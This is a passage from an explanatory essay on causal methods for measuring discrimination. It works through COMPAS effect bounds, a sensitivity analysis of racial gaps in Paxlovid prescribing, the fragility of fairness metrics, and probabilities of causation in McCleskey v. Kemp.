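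The difference can be large, as in the hiring example, where the sharp bounds are −0.60 to +0.40. If an analyst's prior makes every value of the two missing hiring rates equally likely, the middle 95% of the effects runs from −0.49 to +0.29. If another analyst believes that each missing rate is probably within 10 points of the other group's rate, the interval from the same records is about −0.27 to −0.13, entirely below zero.

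The COMPAS interval for making younger defendants older ends at +0.001, so about 100 of the 4,000 sampled populations had an effect above that. The sign of the effect therefore depends on where one cuts off the samples. Rho and colleagues point out that a user can take the smallest and largest samples to approximate worst-case bounds. They did not report these bounds for COMPAS, and 4,000 samples might miss the extremes.

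The age results also suggest that the sampler worked poorly. The three effects must add up to the raw gap of −0.20, which the records fix to within two or three points. In the sampled populations, the sum ranged from −0.34 to −0.14, so many of those populations may not have matched the records closely. The sampler also failed to converge for the effect of age on defendants with few earlier offences. For younger defendants with more than two earlier offences, the estimate was that being over 30 would raise the score, while the direct effect for younger defendants as a whole was to lower it. Both could be true if being older lowers scores mainly for people with few earlier offences, but there is no result for that group.

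The method did better in a simulation with 50,000 records and known effects, where its 95% intervals contained the true values of all three. This supports the method when the causal graph is right, but for COMPAS the main doubt is whether the graph is right.

### Does a spurious effect count as discrimination?

Rho and colleagues argue that it should, at least when the outcome is an algorithm's score and nobody knows everything on the spurious paths. They accept that if actual reoffending differs because Black and white defendants live in different areas, one might not call the difference unfair. But they think a difference in scores can be unfair, because the software may use or infer a person's zip code and so discriminate against Black defendants in practice.

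The objection to calling a purely spurious effect discrimination is that, by definition, it does not change anyone's score. If the learned graph is right, every Black defendant would have had the same score with a different race, so a claim that depends on race having made a difference, like those the Supreme Court considered in *Bostock*, would fail. The spurious effect here also equals the raw 25-point gap, so calling it discrimination amounts to calling the raw gap discrimination, which requires no causal analysis.

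The argument is stronger under disparate impact, which can cover spurious disparities. An organisation can defend itself against such a claim by arguing business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes a strong form of this defence, which allows any disparity along a path, from a weak form, which does not allow a cut-off to increase the disparity. Suppose a program estimates a 49% risk for everyone in one group and 51% for everyone in another, and a court detains everyone above 50%. Under the weak form, the court might be able to defend the 2-percentage-point difference in risk but not the 100-percentage-point difference in detention.

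The defence depends on knowing what produces the spurious effect. In their 2023 analysis, Plečko and Bareinboim considered a hypothetical court that allowed COMPAS to reflect differences in age and sex but not direct or indirect effects of race. The spurious effect on the score (3.8 points) was close to the spurious effect on actual reoffending (3.2 points), so they found no violation there, but they did find violations for the direct and indirect effects. If a court accepted age but rejected sex, an analyst would have to split the spurious effect further, which is possible when the graph names the variables. In the learned graph, the common causes of race and the score are hidden, so a court would have no named variables to accept or reject.

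## Access to the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid: how strong a hidden cause would have to be

If a hidden cause could be of any strength, the records are often consistent with almost any effect, as they were for department A at Berkeley. An analyst can instead ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a finding. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) asked this about racial gaps in access to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*.

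The US Food and Drug Administration authorised Paxlovid for emergency use in December 2021. In the trial behind that decision, the drug cut the risk of hospitalisation or death by 88.9%, according to *Effect of Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir (Paxlovid) on Hospitalization among Adults with COVID-19*. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Outpatient Treatment of COVID-19*, Boehmer, Koumans and colleagues (2022) found that 31.9% of white patients and 20.5% of Black patients got a prescription between April and July 2022. The drug was meant for people at high risk, and the researchers could not adjust for differences in health, so the gap alone does not show that patients at equal risk had unequal access.

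### Equal access for patients at equal risk

Let T be 1 for a patient who got the drug, and let Y(0) be 1 for a patient who would die without it. The estimand is P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1), the share who got the drug among patients who would have died without it. Byun and colleagues call this the "treatment rate among the needy" and define inequity as the difference in this rate between two racial groups.

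Like the measure in the bail study, this is not the effect of changing anyone's race. It also does not distinguish between possible reasons for a gap, such as a doctor being less willing to prescribe, a clinic being too far away, or a patient refusing the drug.

Byun and colleagues used data from a national database of American health records. They compared 87,584 patients who had COVID-19 before the drug was available with 77,412 who had it afterwards, all eligible under the official criteria. They left out hospitals and clinics that treated fewer than 10% of patients, since those might not have recorded every prescription.

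| Patients | Got the drug once it was available | Died before it was available |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| Black | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Asian | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Black patients died more often than white patients before the drug existed and received it less often afterwards. The analysis adjusts for age and six conditions: diabetes, obesity, heart failure, chronic lung disease, narrowed arteries and a past heart attack. A doctor would also know things the analysis leaves out, such as how ill the patient looked.

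### Why patients from before the drug help

Nobody can observe whether a patient who took Paxlovid would have died without it. But before the drug existed, every patient went without it, so no hidden cause could influence both who received it and who died. The death rate in that period therefore directly measures the risk of dying without Paxlovid.

Byun and colleagues then need two assumptions to apply this risk to later patients. Patients with the same recorded characteristics must face the same untreated risk in both periods. Within each racial group, the patients who would die untreated must also have the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods. New variants and vaccination could have made either assumption false.

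Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and 50 get the drug. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so at least 40 of the 90 needy patients got it, and at most 50 did. The treatment rate among the needy is between 44% and 56%. If t is the share of patients who get the drug and r is the share who would die without it, the general bounds are:

- lower bound = (t + r − 1)/r, or 0 if that is negative
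- upper bound = t/r, or 1 if that is larger

When t and r are both 30%, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the data rule out nothing. Recorded characteristics such as age can narrow the bounds. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are old, of whom 18 would die untreated and 16 get the drug. Among the 80 young patients, 12 would die untreated and 14 get the drug. Then 14 to 16 of the 18 old patients who would die untreated get the drug, as do 0 to 12 of the 12 young ones. Altogether, 14 to 28 of the 30 patients who would die untreated get it, or 47% to 93%.

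Byun and colleagues do this for every combination of recorded characteristics and average the results, giving more weight to combinations that were common among patients who died in the earlier period. For Paxlovid, the bounds are still useless. Out of 10,000 Black patients, about 171 would have died untreated and 809 got the drug, so the 809 could include all of the 171 or none.

### Limiting the hidden cause

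To get narrower bounds, Byun and colleagues use a sensitivity model, which is an assumption about how strong the hidden causes can be. They compare patients who look alike in the records but differ in whether they would die untreated. The sensitivity parameter γ limits the ratio between these patients' chances of getting the drug:

1/γ ≤ P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 0, X) / P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1, X) ≤ γ

X stands for the recorded characteristics. If γ is 1, doctors either know nothing about a patient's risk beyond what is in the records, or do not act on what they know. If γ is 1.5, patients who would die could be up to one and a half times as likely to get the drug as similar patients who would survive, or the reverse. If γ has no limit, the bounds are the same as the earlier ones.

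The overall treatment rate t is an average over patients who would die and patients who would survive. Calling the rate among the needy a and the rate among the others b, we have t = r × a + (1 − r) × b. The model says that b is between a/γ and γ × a. Putting these two extremes into the equation gives:

- lower bound on a = t / (r + γ × (1 − r))
- upper bound on a = t / (r + (1 − r)/γ)

The next table applies these formulas to the rates for white and Black patients, without adjusting for recorded characteristics.

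| γ | Needy white patients who got the drug | Needy Black patients who got the drug | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 8.1% | 4.7 |
| 1.1 | 11.6% to 14.0% | 7.4% to 8.9% | 2.7 to 6.6 |
| 1.2 | 10.6% to 15.3% | 6.8% to 9.7% | 1.0 to 8.5 |
| 1.26 | 10.1% to 16.0% | 6.4% to 10.1% | 0 to 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 8.5% to 19.0% | 5.4% to 12.0% | −3.5 to 13.6 |

The interval for the gap widens as γ grows and reaches zero at about 1.26, the breaking point. If hidden causes are weaker than that, needy Black patients got the drug less often than needy white patients. Equal access is possible if they are stronger, but the data do not establish it.

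Because so few patients die, the bounds are close to t/γ and t × γ, and the exact death rate hardly affects them. Halving the death rate for Black patients would change their bounds by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The earlier records are therefore useful mainly for showing which kinds of patients would die.

### The result and the comparison with diabetes

After adjusting for the recorded characteristics and allowing for sampling error, Byun and colleagues put the breaking point at 1.11 for Black and white patients and 1.21 for Black and Asian patients. To judge whether 1.11 is large, they compared it with the influence of diabetes, which raises the risk of severe COVID-19. They predicted each patient's chance of getting the drug with and without diabetes, and the two predictions never differed by more than a factor of 1.09. They concluded that the disparity is real unless some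 hidden cause influenced treatment more than diabetes did.

Diabetes is a weak standard because it hardly affected who got the drug. Age mattered much more. In data from Boehmer and colleagues, doctors prescribed Paxlovid to 39.9% of patients aged 65 to 79 and 20.9% of those aged 20 to 49, a ratio of 1.9. The abstract of the Paxlovid study mentions "important observed covariates" but reports a comparison only for diabetes.

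The margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is also small. On a logarithmic scale, a hidden cause about 1.2 times as strong as diabetes would be enough. The 1.09 is an estimate, and Byun and colleagues give no margin of error for it. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (*Calibrated sensitivity models*, 2024) point out that allowing for such error can make a finding look either more or less robust. They also warn that researchers can make a breaking point seem large by comparing it with a weak factor. Dropping or changing one factor at a time may also mislead if several similar factors have a much larger influence together.

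However, a hidden cause at the breaking point of 1.11 is unlikely, because it would have to work in opposite directions in the two groups. Among white patients, those who need the drug would have to be less likely than others to get it, and among Black patients, more likely. A hidden cause that works the same way in both groups barely changes the relative gap. For example, if patients of either race who need the drug were twice as likely as others to get it, the unadjusted figures would imply that 25% of white patients and 16% of Black patients who need it got it. White patients would still be about 1.6 times as likely to be treated. A hidden cause that worked only among white patients would need a ratio of about 1.23, which is 1.11 squared.

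Vaccination is a good candidate for such a cause because it lowers the risk of death and is not among the recorded characteristics. In *Racial Inequities and Access to COVID-19 Treatment*, Bromley-Dulfano and Barnett (2025) studied 201,964 patients who tested positive in a New England health system. Based on their counts, 31% of vaccinated patients and 16% of unvaccinated patients were prescribed an antiviral. Suppose 30% of patients were unvaccinated and, if untreated, were three times as likely to die as vaccinated patients. Patients who would survive would then be about 1.17 times as likely to get the drug as patients who would die. This ratio is above 1.11, but it would fall short of 1.23 even if it occurred only among white patients. Vaccination alone probably does not explain the gap, but it could together with other hidden causes.

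### What the parameter leaves out

A hidden cause that affects treatment but not risk cannot overturn this finding, because the finding includes that cause's effect. *Predictors of nirmatrelvir–ritonavir receipt among COVID-19 patients*, a study of another large health system, found that 14.3% of eligible patients in the most affluent neighbourhoods got the drug, compared with 8.3% in the most deprived. If Black patients get less treatment because they more often live in deprived neighbourhoods, the unequal access is real, but it would not show that any doctor treated two similar patients differently.

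The month of infection may be another hidden cause. It is not among the recorded characteristics, and the share of patients on Paxlovid rose from 0.6% in January 2022 to about 34% in July. If Black patients tended to fall ill earlier than other patients, they would have had less access even if doctors treated everyone alike in any given month.

Bromley-Dulfano and Barnett found a gap of 10.8 percentage points between white and Black patients. It fell to 3.3 points when they adjusted for health, vaccination, insurance, language and the date of the test. The smaller number is closer to what a claim against individual doctors would need, but it is not a better estimate of inequity as Byun and colleagues define it, because adjusting for insurance removes any disadvantage that comes from worse insurance.

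### Hidden causes in prediction models

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses sensitivity models to bound the direct, indirect and spurious effects of a sensitive attribute on a software prediction. Rho and colleagues estimated the same three effects for COMPAS.

Their sensitivity model extends Zhiqiang Tan's 2006 model, which limits odds instead of probabilities. Suppose a defendant has an even chance of being non-white, given the recorded characteristics. With a parameter of 2, learning the hidden causes could at most double or halve the odds, so the chance could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. With a parameter of 1, the hidden causes add no information about the defendant's race.

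These effects involve nested potential outcomes such as Y(1, M(0)), which existing sensitivity models do not cover. Schröder and colleagues therefore rewrite each effect as a combination of simpler quantities, bound each quantity, and combine the bounds. They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping both bounds on each effect close to zero.

They tested this on simulated data with a hidden cause of both race and the outcome. The table compares three networks on one of the datasets. Accuracy here is the chance that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

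| What the network learned to do | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict accurately | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
| Also be fair, assuming no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Also keep the bounds near zero | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

On another simulated dataset, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.52 when the network had to keep the bounds near zero. A network that predicts nearly the same thing for everyone treats groups alike but is not useful. The simulations are also a weak test of strong hidden causes. Schröder and colleagues raised the average level of the hidden factor from 1 to 4, but its standard deviation was at most about 0.14. The simulated people differed so little in this factor that it could not have distorted the comparison much at any level.

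They also predicted prison sentences for American drug offenders, treating family criminal history and citizenship as hidden and setting the parameter to 2. The ordinary network tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the network with bounds predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so we cannot judge from these results whether 2 was high enough.

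### When a few records are wrong

A simple comparison of error rates can depend on assumptions about the data. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, used the autobounds software to see how much three common problems affect measures of fairness. The recorded outcome may be a poor measure of the real one, as when rearrests are used to measure new crimes. Part of the population may be missing from the data. Or the organisation's other decisions may affect the outcome, as when a bank makes some borrowers more likely to default by charging them higher interest. All the benchmark datasets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

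In one test, researchers trained a model on census income data to have equal error rates across groups (equalised odds). They then assumed that up to 5% of the outcomes could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing. Under those assumptions, the gap in error rates could be as large as the measure permits, even though the model had met the standard.

An invented example shows how a few wrong records can hide a large difference in how often a model misses high earners. Records for 1,000 people list 40 of the 400 women and 100 of the 600 men as having high incomes. The model misses 10 of these women and 25 of these men, which is 25% of each group. If 50 of the records, or 5%, are wrong, the true rates could be very different. Suppose the 30 women the model identified did not have high incomes, and neither did 20 of the 25 men it missed. The model then misses all 10 of the women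 with high incomes but only 5 of the 80 men, or 6%.

Demographic parity requires a model to select the same share of each group. It does not use outcomes, so wrong outcomes do not affect it. Across 14 datasets and three kinds of model, Fawkes and colleagues found it the most robust measure. The most fragile was predictive parity, which requires that the people a model selects turn out to be correct choices equally often in each group. But robustness is not a reason to use demographic parity when the question depends on outcomes. For example, a lender needs to know who would have repaid to find out whether it rejects reliable borrowers more often in one group.

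These are worst cases, and other assumptions can greatly narrow the range. In analysing COMPAS data, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that every recorded reoffence was real and that, among reoffenders of the same race, the chance of getting caught is unrelated to the prediction. Under these assumptions, the data give a single value for the share of reoffenders whom the model misses, however many crimes go unrecorded. But the second assumption fails if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely and the prediction depends on where people live. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise analysts to start with few assumptions and add more later.

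### Who should choose the limit

The data cannot determine a sensitivity parameter, so someone has to defend it with outside knowledge, which is easier if the parameter has a plain meaning. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) quotes the economist James Heckman, who argued in 2000 that bounds would have more influence if they came from "economically interpretable models". Others think it is enough to suppose that the original assumptions may be wrong for some unspecified reason. For discrimination claims Heckman's view seems better, since a judge or a regulator has to be able to dispute the number. A doctor could help judge whether colleagues would notice which patients were likely to die. Police officers could similarly argue about the 5% limit on anti-white stops in the New York police analysis.

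Comparisons with recorded factors help, but they cannot rule out that an important factor is missing, and they are most useful when researchers already know what kinds of factors drive treatment (*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies*, 2025). For some estimands, *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) reports that the comparison is itself difficult. Measuring the missing factor for some patients would be better. Researchers could link vaccination records to a sample of the Paxlovid data, or have doctors read the notes of a few thousand patients and judge how ill they were.

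The analyst should not choose the highest plausible value alone. Someone who already knows that a result stops holding at 1.11 can easily find reasons to set the limit at 1.10 or at 1.2. People who know how the decisions are made can agree on a plausible range in advance, or the analyst can publish the bounds for many values so that readers can look up their own. Break-even ratios in litigation serve a similar purpose.

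An automated audit needs the same care. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes a system that breaks a fairness limit of 0.05. The ruling holds at every strength of hidden cause tested, from 0 to 1.5, and at 1.5 the lower end of the confidence interval is still about 0.21. A company contesting the ruling could ask why the test stopped at 1.5.

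## McCleskey v. Kemp: from a statistical effect to one person's case

A gap in access to a drug concerns whole groups of patients, but most people who sue for discrimination have to show that it changed their own outcome. The US Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) is the best-known test of whether statistics can show this. A man on death row offered strong evidence that race affected death sentences in his state, but lost by five votes to four.

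### The Baldus study

In 1978 a jury in Fulton County, Georgia, convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of killing a white police officer during an armed robbery, and recommended a death sentence. McCleskey later challenged the sentence in federal court using a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The table gives the share of defendants who received a death sentence.

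| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |
| All defendants | 11% | 1% |

Overall, 4% of Black defendants received death sentences, compared with 7% of white defendants, because most of the Black defendants' alleged victims were Black. Death sentence rates differed much more by the victim's race than by the defendant's.

Cases with white victims might have been worse in other ways, so Baldus's team collected data on 230 other variables. In a model that adjusted for 39 of them, defendants charged with killing white people were "4.3 times as likely" to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. Black defendants were only 1.1 times as likely to receive one as other defendants. McCleskey's best argument was therefore that the jury would have spared him if the officer had been Black.

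Baldus testified that race mattered most in cases of middling seriousness, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. In that range, 34.4% of white-victim cases and 14.4% of Black-victim cases ended in a death sentence. He placed McCleskey's case in this range.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, assumed that the study was statistically valid. But to win under the Equal Protection Clause, McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and Powell called the study "clearly insufficient" for that. The majority also rejected a claim under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments.

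Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that a substantial risk of arbitrary sentencing is enough to violate the Eighth Amendment. He read the study as showing that 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death in cases like McCleskey's would not have received that sentence if their victims had been Black. For Georgia as a whole, his figure was 6 of every 11. Justice Harry Blackmun argued that the evidence was strong enough under the Equal Protection Clause to make the state explain its prosecutors' decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens suggested limiting the death penalty to the most serious crimes, for which Georgia juries imposed it regardless of the victim's race. Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991.

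### The probability of necessity

Brennan's fractions estimate what Judea Pearl called the probability of necessity, the probability that an outcome which occurred would not have occurred if the attribute had been different. Here X is 1 if the victim was white, and Y is 1 if the defendant was sentenced to death. The probability of necessity is then P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

Suppose nothing confounds the raw rates, so white-victim and Black-victim cases are alike in every other way that matters. Then, of every 100 defendants, 11 would receive a death sentence if the victim were white, and 1 if the victim were Black. The four response types fit into a table with one unknown, k, the number who would receive a death sentence only if the victim were Black.

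| | Death if victim Black | No death if victim Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death if victim white | 1 − k | 10 + k | 11 |
| No death if victim white | k | 89 − k | 89 |
| Total | 1 | 99 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so k is between 0 and 1. Of the 11 defendants sentenced to death for killing white people, between 10 and 11 would not have been if their victims had been Black, so the probability of necessity is between 0.91 and 1.

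Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that such bounds are sharp. If p₁ is the risk of the outcome with the attribute and p₀ the risk without it, they are:

- lower bound = 1 − p₀/p₁, or 0 if that is negative
- upper bound = (1 − p₀)/p₁, or 1 if that is larger

The lower bound is above one half whenever the risk ratio p₁/p₀ is above 2. If the victim being white never protects a defendant from a death sentence (monotonicity), then k is 0 and the probability equals the lower bound.

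The probability of necessity can be high even when the average effect is small, because it concerns only people who suffered the outcome. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, give the example of a young man deciding whether to have a COVID-19 vaccine. His chance of developing myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, within 28 days is about 3 in 10,000. But for a young man who had the vaccine and developed myocarditis, they estimate a probability of at least 0.97 that the vaccine caused it.

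In the middle range of Baldus's cases, the lower bound is 1 − 14.4/34.4, or 0.58, and the upper bound is 1. Brennan's 20 in 34 is this lower bound, apart from rounding. His 6 in 11 is also a lower bound, based on the 11% rate in white-victim cases and the rate of about 5% in equally serious Black-victim cases. If the adjustment was good enough, the true fractions are at least this large.

### Why odds are not risks

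The 4.3 is a ratio of odds, estimated by logistic regression, although the opinions present it as a ratio of risks. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.3 gives odds of 1.075, which correspond to a risk of 1.075/2.075, or 52%. The risk ratio here is therefore 2.6 rather than 4.3.

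| Risk if victim Black | Risk if victim white | Risk ratio | Lower bound on probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 51.8% | 2.6 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 74.1% | 1.9 | 0.46 |

The correct lower bound is (1 − p₀) × (1 − 1/4.3), which drops below one half once p₀ exceeds about 35%. Treating 4.3 as a risk ratio would give a lower bound of 0.77 in every row and a predicted risk of 172% in the last row.

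The bound is highest for the least serious cases, which is compatible with Baldus's testimony that race mattered most in the middle. In the first row, a white victim adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a death sentence, but the few defendants who receive one probably do so because of the victim's race. In the second row, a white victim adds 32 points, but a larger share of those sentenced to death would have been even if the victim had not been white.

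### What confounding does to the bound

The p₀ in the formula should be the rate at which the white-victim cases would have ended in a death sentence if the victims had been Black. The raw 1% is a poor estimate of that rate if the white-victim cases were more serious. Replacing it with the 5% rate for equally serious cases lowers the bound from 0.91 to 0.55.

It would not take much more to bring the bound down to one half. The true p₀ would need to be 5.5% for the state as a whole, or 17.2% instead of 14.4% in the middle range. The federal trial court, which rejected the study, named factors the data did not fully capture, such as witness credibility and plea offers. Sampling error also matters. Brennan counted 326 cases in the middle range, with a death sentence in about 20%. These roughly 65 death sentences are too few to rule out a lower bound below one half, even without confounding.

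Confounding can also hide causation. In an invented example by Musio and Dawid, a population contains two equally large groups. Exposure raises the risk of some harm from 20% to 80% in one group, where most people are exposed, and lowers it from 80% to 20% in the other, where few people are exposed. Overall, 68% of exposed people and 68% of unexposed people suffer the harm. Accounting for the groups puts the probability of necessity between 0.71 and 1, so the exposure probably caused a given exposed person's harm. An analyst who assumed no confounding would put it between 0 and 0.47 and conclude that the exposure probably did not cause the harm.

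### Adding an experiment

In the hiring example from the beginning, the employer hired 150 of 500 members of a group and 250 of 500 nonmembers. The probability of necessity for a rejected member is the chance that the employer would have hired that person as a nonmember. When confounding is possible, records alone allow any value of this probability from 0 to 1, and so does an experiment alone. Combining them can narrow the range.

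Suppose an experiment shows how many of the 1,000 applicants the employer would have hired if all had been nonmembers. For example, recruiters might judge all the files again with every applicant presented as a nonmember. If the answer is 600, that includes the 250 nonmembers who were hired, so the other 350 must be members. At most 150 of these members actually got the job, so at least 200 of the 350 rejected members, and possibly all of them, would have been hired as nonmembers.

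| Hired if all were nonmembers | Members among them | Probability of necessity for a rejected member |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 150 | 0 to 0.43 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 600 | 350 | 0.57 to 1 |

Every row uses the same records. The middle row shows what an analyst would get by assuming no hidden common cause. A claimant's probability could be well above or well below one half, depending on a number that is not in the records.

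With Y = 1 for the outcome the person complains about, here rejection, Tian and Pearl's general formulas are:

- lower bound = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1), or 0 if that is negative
- upper bound = [P(Y(0) = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1), or 1 if that is larger

The probabilities of Y(0) come from the experiment, and the rest come from the records. For example, if the experiment gives 600, the lower bound is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.35, or about 0.57.

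Tian and Pearl's example is an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. This risk ratio of 1.14 gives a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability of necessity, the chance that a user who died would have lived without the drug. Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 nonusers died. At the experiment's 1.4% death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 nonusers who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

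Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to produce this result, which holds only if both sets of data describe the same kind of patient. Death sentences are harder to study this way because nobody can randomise the race of a real murder victim. Researchers have run experiments with mock jurors, including some Powell cited on whether jurors favour attractive defendants, but mock jurors know that nobody will die. Software is much easier to test because an expert can rerun it on the same file, as in the name swaps with language models. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) argues that causal methods make it possible to verify formally whether an algorithm's decision depended on a sensitive attribute.

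### But-for causes and motivating factors

A but-for cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened, so the probability of necessity is the probability that race was a but-for cause. *Bostock* used this test under Title VII, the main federal law against workplace discrimination, and *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) required it under Section 1981. Civil courts normally require a claim to be more likely true than not, which *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) translates as a probability of causation above 50%.

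An outcome can have several but-for causes. In *The Probability of Causation* (2017), Dawid, Musio and Murtas give the example of a smoker who lives beside a busy road and develops lung cancer. The probability that smoking caused the cancer and the probability that air pollution caused it can add up to more than 1. Powell thought the state did not need to rebut the statistics, partly because McCleskey had committed a crime for which the law allowed the death penalty. But the crime and the victim's race could both have been but-for causes of the sentence.

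Title VII also allows a claimant to win by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed to the decision. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages. If a recruiter counted race against an applicant but would have rejected the person regardless, race was a motivating factor but not a but-for cause. Bounds on the probability of necessity leave out such cases, so the probability that race played some part can be higher than those bounds.

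McCleskey failed a different test from these two. Powell required a discriminatory purpose, and race can be a but-for cause without one. Blackmun quoted researchers who suggested that prosecutors with limited resources might choose the murders that most disturb the majority of the community, which tend to have white victims. The officer's race could therefore have made the difference in McCleskey's case without the prosecutor ever thinking about it. Even a probability of necessity of 1 would not have met the majority's test.

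### When the lower bound is above one half

In a civil case that depends on but-for cause, a lower bound above one half on the probability of causation seems to meet the standard. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a risk ratio above 2 as enough, and they call this rule conservative if there is no confounding. The true probability may be higher than the bound but cannot be lower.

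The objection to the rule is that it gives the same result for everyone in the group. If the victim's race was a but-for cause in 58% of the death sentences in white-victim cases in the middle range, a court relying on this figure would overturn all of them, including the 42% that juries would have imposed anyway. Powell had a similar worry, noting that McCleskey's argument would extend to every Georgia capital case with a Black defendant and a white victim.

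A strict cut-off at one half also errs in the opposite direction. If the probability were known to be 45%, every claimant would lose, although nearly half of them would have been wronged. In a dispute about money, paying each claimant in proportion to the probability would avoid both problems, but a court cannot divide a death sentence in this way.

A lower bound of 0.55 or 0.58 is much weaker than it looks if it depends on an adjustment that may have missed a confounder. A court should at least ask for the bound under plausible amounts of hidden confounding, as in the Paxlovid analysis. The raw 0.91 could withstand much more confounding than the adjusted figures, but it is also the figure most in need of adjustment.

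If the interval runs from below one half to above it, as in the middle row of the hiring table, the statistics do not show whether causation is more likely than not, and the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. A claimant who must prove but-for cause cannot do so with the statistics alone. But if the claimant has already shown that race was a motivating factor, the employer must prove that it would have made the same decision anyway, and the interval does not prove that either.

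Such an interval is not evidence against the claimant. Dawid and colleagues point out that a risk ratio below 2 does not imply a probability of causation below one half. If the risk is 30% with the exposure and 20% without it, for example, the probability could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. The upper bound falls below one half only if the harm is common, so a defendant can rarely use these bounds to show that causation is unlikely.

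Other evidence, such as a recruiter's email or the treatment of a similar applicant, can supply the proof that the statistics lack. *Causality and Association* (2007) quotes an Australian judge who described the sources of evidence in injury claims as "strands in the cable" rather than links in a chain. No single source has to be sufficient by itself.

### Which comparison group?

The bound depends on whom the analyst compares with the claimant. Among Black defendants, the raw rates of 22% and 1% give a lower bound of 0.95. The middle range gives 0.58. For the most serious crimes, Baldus said the race effects "go away", so the lower bound would be about 0. If the claim is about McCleskey's own race, the multiplier of 1.1 gives a lower bound of at most 0.09. The bound also depends on the outcome chosen. Two law review authors later followed Baldus's cases to their final outcomes, and the Death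 Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* reports that Georgia executed defendants convicted of killing white people at 17 times the rate of those convicted of killing Black people.

A sensible rule is to compare cases that are alike in everything the decision-makers knew except race. In principle, more detail can only help. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses background variables to derive narrower bounds, and Musio and Dawid show that data on a mediator can lower the upper bound, in one example from 1 to 0.76. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the analyst knows only part of the causal graph.

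In practice, the number of comparable cases soon becomes too small. Blackmun pointed out that Fulton County charged 17 people with killing police officers between 1973 and 1979, and that only McCleskey was sentenced to death. Only one of the others reached a sentencing hearing. He had killed a Black officer and received a life sentence. These cases closely resemble McCleskey's, but one death sentence is not enough to estimate a rate reliably.

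### Discretion in each case

Powell treated the case differently from an employment case mainly because juries have discretion. Each jury is unique and may consider almost anything about the defendant and the crime. The study combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, whereas an employer's decisions come from one organisation that can explain them.

Blackmun replied that prosecutors make many of the decisions that lead to a death sentence. Prosecutors sought death for 70% of Black defendants with white victims and for 15% of those with Black victims. Fulton County's district attorney had held the job for 18 years and testified that the office had no guidelines on when to seek the death penalty. The office's decisions could be compared much as an employer's can.

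The bounds also hold when juries have discretion. Suppose that all the cases in the middle range were alike and that the jury's mood decided each one, so that the risk of a death sentence was 34.4% with a white victim and 14.4% with a Black one. Someone sentenced to death for killing a white person would have had an 85.6% chance of a different sentence if the victim had been Black and a new jury had decided the case. This chance is within the bounds of 0.58 and 1.

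The trial court had also objected that Baldus's largest model "does not predict the outcome in half of the cases", because its r² was between 0.46 and 0.48. But r² measures the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, not the share of cases it predicts correctly. In the example just given, if there were equal numbers of white-victim and Black-victim cases, a model that gave both risks exactly, and therefore the correct effect of race, would have an r² of only about 0.05.

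### From groups to individuals

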